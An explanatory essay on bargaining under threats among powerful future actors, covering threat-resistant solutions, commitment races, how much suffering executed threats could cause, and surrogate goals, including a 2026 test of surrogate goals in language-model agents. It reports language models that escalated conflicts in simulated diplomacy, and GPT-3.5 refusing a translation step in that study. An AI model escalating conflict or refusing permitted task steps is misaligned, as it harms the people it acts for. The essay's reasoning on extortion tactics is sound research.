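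But the coco value leaves Ada with 110 and Ben with 90 at *w* = 3, just as Nash's solution does. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that the coco value gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting their rivals, purely as bargaining leverage. In a two-player game, if one player becomes able to inflict a harm without any loss to themselves, and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the first can demand $500.

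If Ada found a way to make twice as much suffering from her 10 units, Ben's score at the disagreement point would fall from 70 to 40, and her score in the final bargain would rise from 110 to 125. She would therefore be willing to use nearly 15 units on research to find it. Those units could then not be used to produce monuments or happiness, even if nobody ever used the discovery.

Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only solution that meets a short list of conditions. A solution that doesn't reward threats therefore has to break one of them, and Diffractor drops the condition that a player can never lose by gaining an extra option. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel can only go straight, so a sensible opponent gets out of the way. Giving this driver a steering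 wheel makes them worse off, because the opponent can then demand that they take turns swerving.

The proof relies on this condition at a crucial step. If Ada could do nothing except make 10 units of suffering, and Ben had a button that gave her 110 and him 90, he would press it, since he would otherwise get 70. If extra options can never hurt Ada, she must still get at least 110 once she is free to do other things. But Ben might reasonably press the button for someone who cannot avoid causing suffering and refuse to press it for someone who could stop. This resembles the difference between Ada's by-product deal and her extortion, except that here the difference depends on what she is able to do.

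### Fallbacks that both sides would choose

Diffractor's first alternative changes the disagreement point by requiring each party's fallback to be its best response to the other's if talks fail. The parties divide the gains from agreement over that point equally. Ada's best response to a breakdown is to build monuments with all 100 of her units. The disagreement point is therefore 100 for each party, and Ben gives up nothing at any value of *w*.

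In a Nash equilibrium, each party's choice is a best response to the other's. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties can also coordinate through a shared random signal, much as drivers use a traffic light. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute, and any mixture of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium. However, a game may have many, some much better for one party than for the other, so the parties might first have to bargain over which one to use as the starting point. With more than two parties, it is also unclear how to value a group, because its value depends on whether everyone outside it cooperates or fights.

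One reader objected in the comments that the threatening fallback isn't absurd, because Ada can commit in advance to making suffering if bargaining breaks down, and this gets her a better bargain if Ben responds to it. The objection is a strong one against anyone who expects Ada to behave as though she could never commit in advance, but it is weaker if we treat the rule as one both parties agree to follow.

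The same reader noted that the rule gives people an extra reason to change their own preferences before bargaining. Suppose Ada altered herself to get 1.1 points from each unit of suffering she makes. Making 10 units would then be her best response if bargaining broke down. With *w* = 3, this would leave her with 101 points and Ben with 70. An equal division of the gains would give her 115.5 units of resources for monuments, more than she got from the original threat. The change would also benefit her under the coco value, but by only 5.5 units instead of 15.5.

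Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, which doesn't require picking a disagreement point. It averages the results of games in which different players have the initiative, so that players no longer gain by lowering each other's payoffs. Diffractor proved that the ROSE value stays the same if players are given buttons for destroying one another's payoffs, however powerful the buttons are. Under it, Ada and Ben would get 100 each, and Ada would have no reason to spend anything on better ways of producing suffering.

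Under this approach, someone with a harmful option can still be paid not to use it, but no more than they would gain from using it. In the by-product case at *w* = 1, the clean building method leaves Ada 2 units worse off, so Ben would pay her at most 2 to use it. Under Nash's formula he would pay 6, because the formula also counts the 10 points he would lose from the suffering. The smaller payment seems closer to fair compensation, and it gives Ada much less reason to start building the dirty way.

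The ROSE value can also underpay honest suppliers. Suppose a baker has already made a loaf that he would otherwise throw away. Under the ROSE value, the customer would pay him about a cent, which doesn't cover his ingredients. He needs to agree on a price before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, a customer who is certain to want bread could agree to pay $1.01, and one with an even chance of wanting it could agree to pay $2.02 if she does. Suppliers who raced to make happiness before agreeing on payment would have the same problem as the baker who has already baked his loaf.

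Diffractor is unsure that the ROSE value is the right answer. The proof that it is the only threat-resistant solution covers only games in which one player can act and the other can only pay, which includes the case where Ben can't hurt Ada. Without transferable payoffs, a game can have several ROSE solutions. The hardest problem is that an offer of a bonus for compliance can be difficult to distinguish from a threat to withhold one, as it was when Ada said she would stop making happiness unless Ben paid.

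Ada would gain 10 units by insisting on the coco value at *w* = 3, so she needs a reason to accept the ROSE value instead. She might accept it if she didn't know whether she or Ben would be better at causing harm. If each was equally likely to gain 10 units from the other, the coco value would bring her nothing on average, and both would waste resources trying to become better at causing harm. Once she knows that she is better at it, that reason no longer applies, and she would need to expect that Ben, or others whose cooperation she wants, would refuse any other terms.

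### Gauthier's starting point

The philosopher David Gauthier gave a moral version of this last reason. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to derive morality from what rational people would agree to if each cared only about their own goals. He assumed that they would know their own talents and advantages, whereas some theorists imagine people bargaining without knowing who they are. But he didn't let them start from whatever they could extract by force.

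Gauthier adapted a condition from John Locke and called it the Lockean proviso. Roughly, nobody may make others worse off than they would have been with no interaction, except where this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself. Without Ada, Ben would score 100. Carrying out her threat would put him below that, and she doesn't need it to protect her own position, so the threat can't count in the starting point and both begin at 100.

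The exception seems to allow her by-product. If she did not have to deal with Ben, she would build by her usual, dirty method and score 100, whereas the clean method would give her 98. On a plain reading, she may therefore start bargaining from the dirty method and ask Ben for something in return for giving it up. She could not do so if she had adopted it only to have something to trade.

Ada's reason for accepting the proviso is that people who can recognise a threatener will refuse to cooperate with her, and this reason is stronger when their cooperation is worth more. Suppose *w* = 3 and that if Ben refuses to bargain, Ada carries out her threat and scores 90. If they have nothing to gain from working together, she gets 110 if her threat succeeds and 100 if she accepts the proviso, so the threat is worth making if Ben will bargain more than half the time. If they could also complete a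 joint project worth an extra 30 points, she would get 125 if he bargained under threat and 115 if she accepted the proviso, so the threat would be worth making only if he would bargain more than 71 per cent of the time.

This reasoning protects only people whose cooperation the strong party wants. Gauthier's proviso gives Ada no reason to spare a civilisation that has nothing to offer her, or that can't tell whether she is a threatener. It also requires her to follow a moral rule before any agreement exists, on the grounds that she would have accepted the rule in an imagined negotiation. If she cares only about monuments, that doesn't obviously give her a reason to follow it now.

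The economist James Buchanan let the parties' power affect the bargain from the start. As Gaus (2018) explains in *In Defense of (Some) Vainglory*, on Buchanan's account it is rational for people who would otherwise be enslaved to accept what their masters offer, unless they think they could get a better deal by rebelling. Gaus thinks that a society of only self-interested people has trouble keeping its terms fair, and that proud people, who refuse gains they find demeaning, make fair terms more stable. If Ada knew that Ben was proud in this way, she might do better to start from 100 each, even if she knew nothing of Gauthier's theory.

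## When would threats be carried out, and how much value would be lost?

In Nash's model, threats change the terms of an agreement, but nobody carries them out. Carrying out a threat wastes points that the two sides could have shared. Bargainers who know everything relevant about each other should be able to find a division that both prefer, so they would carry out a threat only if bargaining failed.

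*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines conflict broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. This includes lawsuits and the overfishing of a shared lake. The paper is about AI systems that act for owners with different interests, but most of the causes of conflict it lists would affect any bargainers.

### What each side doesn't know

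Suppose Ada doesn't know how much Ben minds suffering. Six in ten actors like him have *w* = 3, and the other four have *w* = 1. She binds herself to make 10 units of suffering unless he meets a single, final demand. If she asks for 9 units, both kinds comply, and she gains 9. If she asks for 29, only those with *w* = 3 comply. She gains 29 six times in ten and loses 10 four times in ten, for an average gain of 13.4. So she asks for 29, expecting a 40% chance that she will have to carry out the threat.

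Ada has made no mistake. As Hammond and colleagues explain, a bargainer who is unsure about the other side must weigh the reward of a bigger demand against the risk of refusal, and the best choice often involves some risk. Ben could tell her that his *w* is only 1, but someone with *w* = 3 would save 20 units by convincing her that his *w* was 1, so she has no reason to believe him.

Ben may also be unsure whether Ada is willing to carry out her threat. Suppose she demands 5 units, and he knows that three in five such threats are bluffs. At *w* = 1 he expects to lose 4 points by refusing and 5 by giving in, so he refuses, and two times in five the threatened suffering occurs. An actor who is bound to carry out a threat would like to prove it, but bluffers will try to look just as determined.

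Hammond and colleagues point out that greater intelligence does not necessarily solve this problem, because each side has reasons to hide what it knows. Verifiable evidence can help. If Ben could open his mind to inspection and show that his *w* is 1, Ada would ask him for 9 instead of 29, leaving him with 91 points instead of 90. Anyone who refused inspection would then reveal that they had something to hide. Ada could ask every target for slightly less than they would lose by refusing, and nobody would create any suffering. But her average gain would rise from 13.4 to 21, so openness would also make threats more profitable.

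### Mistakes that nobody can take back

Even after Ben has refused, both of them would rather settle than see the suffering. Ada could lower her demand, but if Ben expected that, he would always refuse the first demand and wait for a lower one. To make her first demand effective, she has to commit to not lowering it, which also prevents her from correcting a misjudgment.

Hammond and colleagues describe the same difficulty with automated weapons. A threat to retaliate may be credible only if no human can stop the retaliation. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack left its leaders unable to order one. This made the threat of retaliation more credible but left little chance of calling off a launch that began by mistake. Some errors happen even when people can intervene. In 2003, an automated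 American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted its assessment.

A machine that carries out Ada's threats could also fail to detect that a target has paid. In the earlier case where she made 100 threats and five targets refused, she created 50 units of suffering. If her machine mistook one payment in a hundred for a refusal, it would carry out about one extra threat, and the suffering would rise to nearly 60 units.

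Bargainers can also be wrong about what others will accept. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating system trained against too narrow a range of opponents may become badly overconfident when the stakes are high. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated conflicts in some form, despite having peaceful alternatives. Those models are now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence about superintelligent bargainers, but it is a reason not to assume that software will be level-headed by default.

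### Commitment helps both cooperation and extortion

Binding commitments can make mistakes permanent, but being unable to make them can also cause conflict. Some historians argue that Germany's fear of a rising Russia was a major cause of the First World War. Hammond and colleagues note that, on this account, the two countries might have avoided war if Russia could have bound itself not to use its growing power to expand.

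They therefore call the ability to commit "dual-use". An AI system that can bind itself to erase private information is easier to trust with secrets than a person, who can't forget at will. But binding promises can also make threats more profitable. A ransomware victim will pay only if she expects to get her files back, so a hacker who can bind himself to restore them will collect more ransoms.

According to Hammond and colleagues, the ability to commit generally strengthens those who use it carefully, so powerful actors have good reason to acquire it. Careless commitments can be expensive even when they are friendly. The restaurant chain Red Lobster lost money on its "Endless Shrimp" offer, which some people have blamed for its bankruptcy.

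### The race to commit first

Two actors who can both commit may do worse than two who can't. For example, Ada and Ben could bind themselves to different ideas of a fair bargain. At *w* = 3, the coco value gives Ada 110 points and Ben 90, while the ROSE value gives each of them 100. If Ada binds herself to accept no less than 110 and Ben binds himself to accept no less than 100, their demands add up to 210 points, but only 200 are available. The talks fail, Ada carries out her threat, and she ends with 90 points and Ben with 70.

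Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that consequentialists will hurry to make commitments, and that commitments made too soon can end in disaster. By consequentialists he means actors who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options arose. If such an actor finds that someone has already committed to a threat, it gives in if doing so now leads to a better outcome, even if the threat was malicious. Others who know this have a reason to commit before it does.

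Suppose Ada and Ben can complete a joint project worth 30 points. Each chooses whether to commit to taking 20 points or nothing, without knowing the other's choice. If neither commits, they get 15 each. If only one commits, the other does best to accept 10. If both commit, the project fails.

Ada would commit if she were sure that Ben would stay flexible, and she would stay flexible if she were sure that he would commit. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits a third of the time. Committing then gives an average of 20 × 2/3 = 13.3 points, the same as staying flexible. Both commit one time in nine, and the project then fails.

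Now suppose that Ada backs her commitment with a threat to create 10 units of suffering, which would lower both their scores by 10 at *w* = 1. A clash would then be worse for both of them, so each commits only a fifth of the time. They clash less often, one time in 25, and each can expect 14 points. That is still slightly less than the 15 each would get if they had agreed to split the points evenly, and Ada sometimes has to create the suffering.

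The race begins when Ada and Ben can choose at different times. If Ada binds herself first and Ben finds out, he has to accept 10, so she wants to act early, before she has learned much about him. Ben may want to bind himself before checking what she has done, because once he knows she has committed, he would do better to give in. Both then have a reason to make their most important decision before they know much about each other.

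Actors capable enough to run a galaxy might foresee this problem and avoid it, and they would certainly have an interest in doing so, but skill at most other problems doesn't guarantee skill at this one. Careful thought takes time, and delay here can be harmful. A capable actor might also expect its rivals to be quick, and so decide even sooner. Or it may have bound itself, or its successors, before it became wise enough to know better.

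### How much suffering would a unit of resources make?

The damage from an executed threat depends on how much suffering the threatener can produce. The basic example uses Shulman's guess in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* that optimised hardware would produce as much pleasure per joule as pain.

He gave two reasons for it. Pleasure and pain both have to be connected to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection, and he expected those connections to need similar computing power for each. He also thought people's experience of pain misleads them. A deadly injury may hurt more than an orgasm pleases, but that is because animals evolved to reproduce, and death ends all of an animal's chances to do so while a single mating adds only one. A designer who just wants the most pleasure or the most pain has no such reason to make one stronger than the other.

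In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating nerves easily produces horrific pain, while pleasure seems hard to induce. Shulman considered this another argument from evolved creatures. Another reply suggested that their pain might be so easy to trigger because an animal can detect an injury at one spot on its body, so evolution could wire pain directly to particular nerves, while the things that are good for an animal are harder to identify. Artificial minds would not need the same wiring.

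Shulman concluded that pleasure would outweigh suffering if people made even moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and that quite weak benevolence could be enough to cause this. Threats could shift the balance towards suffering.

Knutsson thinks the comparison may be meaningless. He asks whether it takes more energy to produce fear or pride, and imagines measuring them in "fearons" and "pridons". Nobody could answer without knowing what one unit of each was, and he sees the same problem with pleasure and pain. One proposal is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes that someone can detect. But a machine built to pass through as many of these differences as possible might not seem to us to be suffering very badly.

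Knutsson also points out that Shulman's comparison covers only the energy used to run the hardware, not the cost of designing and building it, including the software. He notes that pain-producing hardware might be cheaper or easier to create. If it were so much cheaper that each unit of Ada's resources made two units of suffering, Ben would be in the same position as if his *w* had doubled. Hedonium could instead be cheaper, since more people would presumably work on designing it, although much of what they learned about pleasure would probably help someone who wanted to make pain.

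Knutsson's last point is about how intense the suffering would be. The hardware that produces the most total pain might make one mind suffer terribly or a vast number suffer mildly, and Shulman's argument doesn't establish which. A threatener would make whatever her target most wanted to prevent, rather than try to maximise total pain. For many people, that would be the most extreme suffering possible.

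Some views deny that pleasure and pain are symmetric, even in principle. An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering considers the theory that people mainly act to satisfy needs and desires. If so, nothing may be better than perfect contentment. Some followers of Epicurus similarly held that no pleasure is greater than the absence of pain. On this view, hedonium is no better than quiet contentment, but dolorium is no less bad.

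### Equal intensity and equal importance

Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, accepts Shulman's symmetry but still thinks that suffering matters more. He compares the processes that make up happiness and suffering, such as learning, memory and the urge to continue or escape, and finds that most processes in one have a counterpart in the other. He therefore thinks it plausible that some possible mind could feel a pleasure as intense as the pain of torture. But he denies that creating the pleasure would be as important as preventing the pain.

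Tomasik asks the reader to imagine a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and bliss equally intense. He finds it obvious that nobody should press it, and suspects that at least half of people would agree, though he had no survey to back this up. Some might refuse because the result is unfair, or because pressing the button would make them responsible for the torture. He thinks making one person experience all three lives in turn wouldn't help, because during the torture that person would still wish not to exist.

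Ord objects that this imposes an outsider's scale on the people concerned. If someone would accept an hour of pain for a larger pleasure, he says, overruling them is like saying that mushrooms are bad for everyone because one dislikes them. Tomasik answers that people have no single scale. A person may calmly agree to be tortured for a reward and then, during the torture, be willing to give up every future reward to make it stop. He sides with the person being tortured. He also reports a reply from several readers that someone in extreme bliss might accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it. It is hard to see why a judgment made during torture should count if one made during bliss does not.

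This disagreement greatly affects how much value would be lost to threats. If the worst suffering outweighs any amount of happiness, then no amount of hedonium can make up for even one executed threat to create such suffering.

### What executed threats would cost on different moral views

Suppose that, out of every 100 units of resources in the universe, 50 go to happiness, 2 go to executed threats and the other 48 go to things that are neither good nor bad. If suffering counts the same as happiness, the total value is 50 − 2 = 48. If it counts 10 times as much, the total is 30, and if it counts 100 times as much, the total is −150. The total is zero if suffering counts 25 times as much as happiness.

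*Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in *Better Futures* (2025), includes a similar calculation in its notes. If good and bad count equally, executed threats that took 1 per cent of all resources would lower the value of the future by at most 2 percentage points, one for the suffering and one for the good that the same resources could have done. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the future would be worse than nothing even if the other 99 per cent of resources did as much good as possible.

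Those calculations assume that value is unbounded, so more happiness always makes the world better at the same rate. On a bounded view, there is a limit to how good the world can be, and perhaps to how bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse show that the damage then depends on whether the view sums goods and bads together or apart. Summing them together means subtracting the bads from the goods and then applying the limit to the result, while summing them apart means limiting the goods by themselves and then subtracting the bads.

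The table applies several such views to the same universe. Where a view has a limit, it is set at 2 points, which is far less than the happiness available. The limit would be this low if a modest part of the universe were enough to achieve everything the view values.

| View | Best possible score | Score at weight 1 | At weight 10 | At weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 100 | 48 | 30 | −150 |
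| Upper limit only, summed together | 2 | 2 | 2 | −150 |
| Upper and lower limits, summed apart | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper limit only, summed apart | 2 | 0 | −18 | −198 |

Each row uses its own scale, so a score is best compared with the highest score in its row. When a bounded view sums goods and bads together, spare happiness offsets the suffering, and the threats do no damage until suffering weighs more than 24 times as much as happiness. When the view sums them separately, spare happiness can't offset any suffering. Two units of suffering then cancel all the good in the world at a weight of 1, and with no lower limit, the total falls further as the weight rises.

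MacAskill and Moorhouse reach similar conclusions by asking whether the future would be mostly great, meaning at least half as good as the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. They assume that executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources. Given that, they think a mostly great future is likely if value has an upper limit, goods and bads are summed together, and bads don't weigh very heavily. They think it is unlikely if bads do weigh heavily, though the table suggests that a large enough surplus of happiness could still make up for the loss.

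They also think a mostly great future is unlikely on any bounded view that adds up goods and bads separately. If the lower limit is at least as far from zero as the upper one, a large civilisation would probably reach both, and the total would be zero at best. If there is no lower limit, or a much more distant one, the future would probably be worse than nothing. On an unbounded view, they think a mostly great future is unlikely if bads weigh heavily and are uncertain otherwise, mainly because linear values leave so little to gain from trade.

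They add that bads might count for more because some may take far fewer resources to make than any good that could compensate for them. They also expect a threat to do harm to give more leverage than a threat to destroy or withhold something good, for the same resources. Both points conflict with Shulman's symmetry unless the target gives suffering extra weight. If he were right about the energy and resources needed to produce each, and the target weighed happiness and suffering equally, threatening to create ten units of dolorium would give no more leverage than threatening the loss of ten units of hedonium.

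Payments to threateners are also a loss, and Forethought thinks these payments could take most of the resources of people with the right moral view. In the example, suppose targets had also handed over 10 units that would otherwise have gone to happiness. Those payments would do five times as much damage as the executed threats at a weight of 1, but half as much at a weight of 10.

### Could executed threats dominate the future?

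MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that threats could remove most of the value of a future built on trade and compromise, or even make it worse than extinction. They think preventing threats is worth serious effort, even if it requires some sacrifice. They also say that they haven't studied the subject closely and that there is very little public writing on it, partly because discussing threats might encourage them.

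MacAskill's own estimate is less gloomy. Allowing for uncertainty about ethics, he gives bads roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods, and he expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods. At those weights, the universe in the example would still score between 30 and 42. For now, he suspects that making good futures better is usually a higher priority than preventing vast suffering, though he says he is far from certain.

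The main reason to expect few executed threats is that carrying them out is a waste for everyone. A threatener who foresees a refusal has no reason to make the threat, unless she wants to impress somebody else. The 2 per cent figure may also be too high. Ada and Ben have 200 units between them, so a threat of 10 units puts 5 per cent of their resources at risk. For executed threats to use up 2 per cent of all resources, every pair of actors would have to be in a similar position, and two threats in five would have to end in refusal. In the joint project example, where Ada has to create suffering only one time in 25, the share is 0.2 per cent.

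If threateners don't lose overall, the total they spend on carrying out threats also can't exceed the total they extort, which can't exceed what their targets own.

This limit still allows for disaster if suffering is weighted heavily. Suppose altruists own 50 of every 100 units of resources and lose 5 of them to extortion, while threateners spend another 5 on carrying out threats. If a unit of suffering counts 10 times as much as a unit of happiness, the threats subtract 50 from the remaining 45 units of happiness, leaving a total of −5. If it counts 100 times as much, threats carried out with half a per cent of all resources could cancel 50 units of happiness.

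The limit also assumes that threateners judge their chances correctly on average. Actors with long experience of one another might do so, but those who bind themselves early in a commitment race have no such experience. If they misjudge how often others will give in, they can use far more resources on causing suffering than they gain from their threats.

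## How can a target make threats unprofitable or less harmful?

A target can make threateners less likely to misjudge its response by committing to that response in advance. Suppose Ben binds himself never to give in to a threat, and Ada knows it. If she threatened him with 10 units of suffering, she would gain nothing and lose 10 units, so she leaves him alone and both score 100.

This argument covers every threat made for gain, because Ada makes such a threat only if she expects a response, but it doesn't cover harm she would cause anyway. In the by-product case, Ben would end up with 90 points instead of 96 if he refused on principle to pay for the clean building method. Similarly, a tenant who ignores the prospect of eviction for unpaid rent because he sees it as a threat will lose his home, since the landlord can let it to someone else. Ben therefore has to distinguish threats from offers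 before he can safely refuse, and Ada has good reason to make her threats look like by-products.

A refusal policy also protects Ben only if Ada learns of it and believes it before she commits herself. The higher *w* is, the surer she has to be that he will refuse, because she can demand more from someone who cares more about suffering. At *w* = 5, Ben might have to convince her that the chance of refusal is above about five in six. The people who most want to prevent suffering therefore need the firmest reputation for refusing, but they will also find it hardest to refuse.

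Some threateners may have bound themselves already. Suppose Ada built a machine long ago that makes 10 units of suffering whenever a target refuses to pay, and she can't switch it off. Ben now gets 95 points if he pays and 90 if he refuses. One argument for refusing anyway is that the date of her commitment shouldn't matter. If she built the machine because she predicted that people like Ben would pay, a reliable disposition to refuse would have stopped her, and he has that disposition only if he refuses in cases like this one. This argument fails against a threatener who never predicted anything about him and threatens everyone. Ben's refusal can't have influenced that threatener, though it may discourage others who are watching.

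A target known for refusing threats might even attract a threatener who wants others to see her carry out a threat. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible, so Ada could choose to make an example of Ben.

Whether refusal is worth these risks depends on *w*. Suppose many actors could each threaten to cause 10 units of suffering and demand 5 units of resources. If Ben always gives in, they all threaten him, and he loses 5 points to each. If he always refuses and a fraction *f* of them carry out threats anyway, he loses 10 × *w* × *f* points per actor on average. Refusing is better when *f* is below 1/(2*w*), which is a half at *w* = 1, a tenth at *w* = 5 and one in 200 at *w* = 100.

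### Giving in some of the time

Ben can also pay only some of the time. By the break-even formula, Ada loses resources on average by threatening him if he pays less than two-thirds of the time. Suppose he binds himself to pay with 60 per cent probability, using a random draw that both can check. A threat would then lose her 1 unit on average, so she does better to build monuments. If she has already bound herself, Ben averages 93 points instead of the 90 he would get by always refusing, and the expected suffering falls from 10 units to 4.

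The probability that Ben gives in has to fall as the demand rises, or Ada could make up for the refusals by asking for more. If carrying out the threat would use 10 of her units, Ben can give in to a demand of 2 up to 83 per cent of the time, but to a demand of 9 only up to 53 per cent.

The same rule works for offers that seem unfair. In the joint project worth 30 points, suppose Ada insists on 20 and Ben thinks 15 is fair. If he accepts slightly less than three-quarters of the time, she averages slightly less than 15 and gains nothing by insisting. He still gets 10 points most of the time, whereas if he always refused, he would lose the project every time. Ada may sincerely believe 20 is fair, perhaps because she thinks she did more of the work. They can then complete most of their projects without agreeing on what is fair.

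Ben needs to know a good deal about Ada to choose the right probability of paying. If she has found a way to carry out the threat with only 4 units, she breaks even when he pays 44 per cent of the time, and his 60 per cent gives her an average profit of 1.4. So she would like him to overestimate how many units she needs. If he has no idea how many that is, he can be sure of deterring her only by always refusing.

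Refusing some of the time can also fail to make threats unprofitable when carrying them out brings the threatener benefits from outside the bargain. If each threat Ada carries out frightens two other targets into paying 5 units each, those payments offset her loss from carrying it out, and she profits however rarely Ben pays. Governments similarly benefit from prosecuting tax evaders, because a conviction encourages other people to pay, so a lone citizen who refused to pay tax one year in three would not make taxation unprofitable.

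Ben also needs a commitment as strong as Ada's to carry out his refusals. When the draw requires him to refuse a bound threatener, giving in would leave him 5 points better off at *w* = 1 and 45 points better off at *w* = 5. Two sides that never agree on what is fair will also keep losing projects. Ben could avoid this by moving his idea of fairness towards Ada's after each failure, but that would give her a reason to insist on more.

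### Giving threats a harmless target

Refusal and partial refusal prevent threats by making them unprofitable, but they don't reduce the harm when somebody carries one out. A surrogate goal, which a target adopts in addition to its existing goals, is meant to remove that harm by directing threats at something harmless instead of what the target really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

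In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. Alice makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob then threatens to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, she is still alive.

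Ben could do the same with blank grey cubes. He needs an event that would use as much of Ada's resources as the suffering but harm nobody, so suppose that ten cubes take 10 units to make and neither of them has any use for cubes. He binds himself to respond to a threat of cubes exactly as he would to a threat of suffering, giving her just as much, just as often, and he lets Ada verify this. Threatening to make cubes now works equally well for her. The table shows the results for a demand of 5 units at *w* = 1, scoring Ben only by what he originally cared about.

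| Ada's threat | Ben pays | Ben refuses and Ada carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of suffering | Ada 105, Ben 95 | Ada 90, Ben 90 |
| Ten cubes | Ada 105, Ben 95 | Ada 90, Ben 100 |

Replacing the suffering with cubes is a safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves no party worse off, however the original game would have gone. If Ben would have paid, the change makes no difference to either party. If he would have refused, he gains 10 points and Ada loses nothing. They can both accept the change without agreeing on how likely he is to pay. By contrast, if Ben offered Ada a fixed sum never to threaten him, they would first have to agree on what her threats were worth.

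But Ada has no reason to prefer cubes to suffering, since both threats work equally well. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, suggest that the target could become slightly less likely to give in to the threat of suffering. Ada would then choose cubes. But a threatener who ignored the cubes, perhaps out of incompetence, would meet more refusals and cause more suffering.

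### Why the threatener must not lose

Once Ada threatens cubes instead of suffering, Ben will be tempted to refuse every time, because cubes aren't bad by his original values. But if Ada foresees this, she will go back to threatening suffering. The surrogate goal works only if Ben keeps acting as though the cubes were terrible.

Baumann gives another reason for leaving the threatener's prospects unchanged. If surrogate goals made threats less profitable, threateners might punish anyone who adopted one. They would target what that person originally cared about, because nothing else could deter someone who had not yet adopted the new goal. A surrogate goal that made threats more profitable would also be bad, because it would attract more of them.

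If a surrogate goal leaves the threatener's prospects unchanged, Ben remains as open to exploitation as before. If he used to give in to 80 per cent of threats, he still does, and his payments still make the threateners richer. Baumann therefore treats surrogate goals as a partial remedy, to combine with others. He suggests adopting the surrogate goal before a policy of refusing threats, so that if threateners punish the target for that policy, they will aim at the harmless goal.

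### Getting the details right

Threateners differ in ways that the target can't see. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann) lists private information as one of two key obstacles. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much they would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through third parties' reactions.

Suppose creating suffering would damage Ada's reputation, at a cost to her equivalent to another 3 units, but nobody would mind the cubes. If Ben gives in 70 per cent of the time, a threat of suffering loses her 0.4 units on average, while a threat of cubes gains her 0.5. His surrogate goal has attracted a threat she would not otherwise have made. He could make cube threats unprofitable by giving in to them only 65 per cent of the time. But Cora, who has no reputation to lose, would then threaten him with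 suffering, because this still gains her 0.5. If Ben can't tell Ada from Cora, no single rate of giving in to cube threats both deters Ada and leads Cora to threaten cubes instead of suffering.

The same problem arises when circumstances change. Platinum might become cheap to mine, or so valuable for other uses that nobody would waste it on a sphere. Baumann recommends a surrogate whose cost rises and falls with that of the original harm. The size of the surrogate threat should also be adjustable. If Ben minded every extra cube, Ada could make her threat bigger by threatening more cubes, but if he cared only about whether any existed, she could make it bigger only by adding suffering.

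The new goal must not distract Ben from his old ones when nobody is threatening him. He could choose to care about something that almost never exists by chance, like a sphere of an exact size, or care about cubes only when someone makes them to carry out a threat. For the second option, he would need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers difficult.

Suffering poses a particular problem for surrogate goals because many people may care about it. If ten people would each pay to prevent suffering but only Ben minds cubes, Ada may prefer to threaten suffering because that puts pressure on all ten. To avoid this, all ten would need to adopt the same surrogate goal. But each might do better with a rare goal that few threateners bother to target, and Baumann doesn't know how they would coordinate.

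Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar device, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. Once Alice really cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect it with another surrogate, or to stop caring about it so that nobody can threaten her with it. Baumann replies that she could commit to making no further changes. An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance might not need to change its goals. It could treat cube threats as if they were serious, because that policy serves its original values best.

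In Baumann's most ambitious version, the surrogate event is something good. Ben could commit himself to treating a threat to create hedonium as he treats a threat to create dolorium. If he refused Ada's demand and she carried out the threat, she would make 10 units of happiness, and he would end up with 110 points by his original values. Baumann calls this version "particularly brittle". Ben would have to keep wanting happiness everywhere else, and Ada would have to believe that he would meet her demand to prevent the thing he most wants.

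### Trying surrogate goals on language models

In their 2026 experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give surrogate goals to agents built on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a place in its business directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The researchers wanted the agent to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as to the real one, and to ignore a third version in which the company makes a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

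The researchers had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before testing them. Some seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers used new instructions to make the responses more varied and to tell the models to ignore pointless threats.

They then compared four methods. The simplest was a written instruction that explained surrogate goals. The second was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired behaviour. The third method queried the model three times, first to check for a surrogate threat, then to translate it into the corresponding real threat, and finally to decide how to respond to the translation. The fourth added fine-tuning for the translation step. The queries were separate, so the last one didn't reveal that the original threat was harmless. That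 information might have made the model less likely to give in, just as Ben is tempted not to give in.

Fine-tuning produced the responses closest to those for real threats, and the three-step method did almost as well. The written instruction did much worse on every model. GPT-3.5, the only model the researchers fine-tuned, often refused to translate threats, so its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

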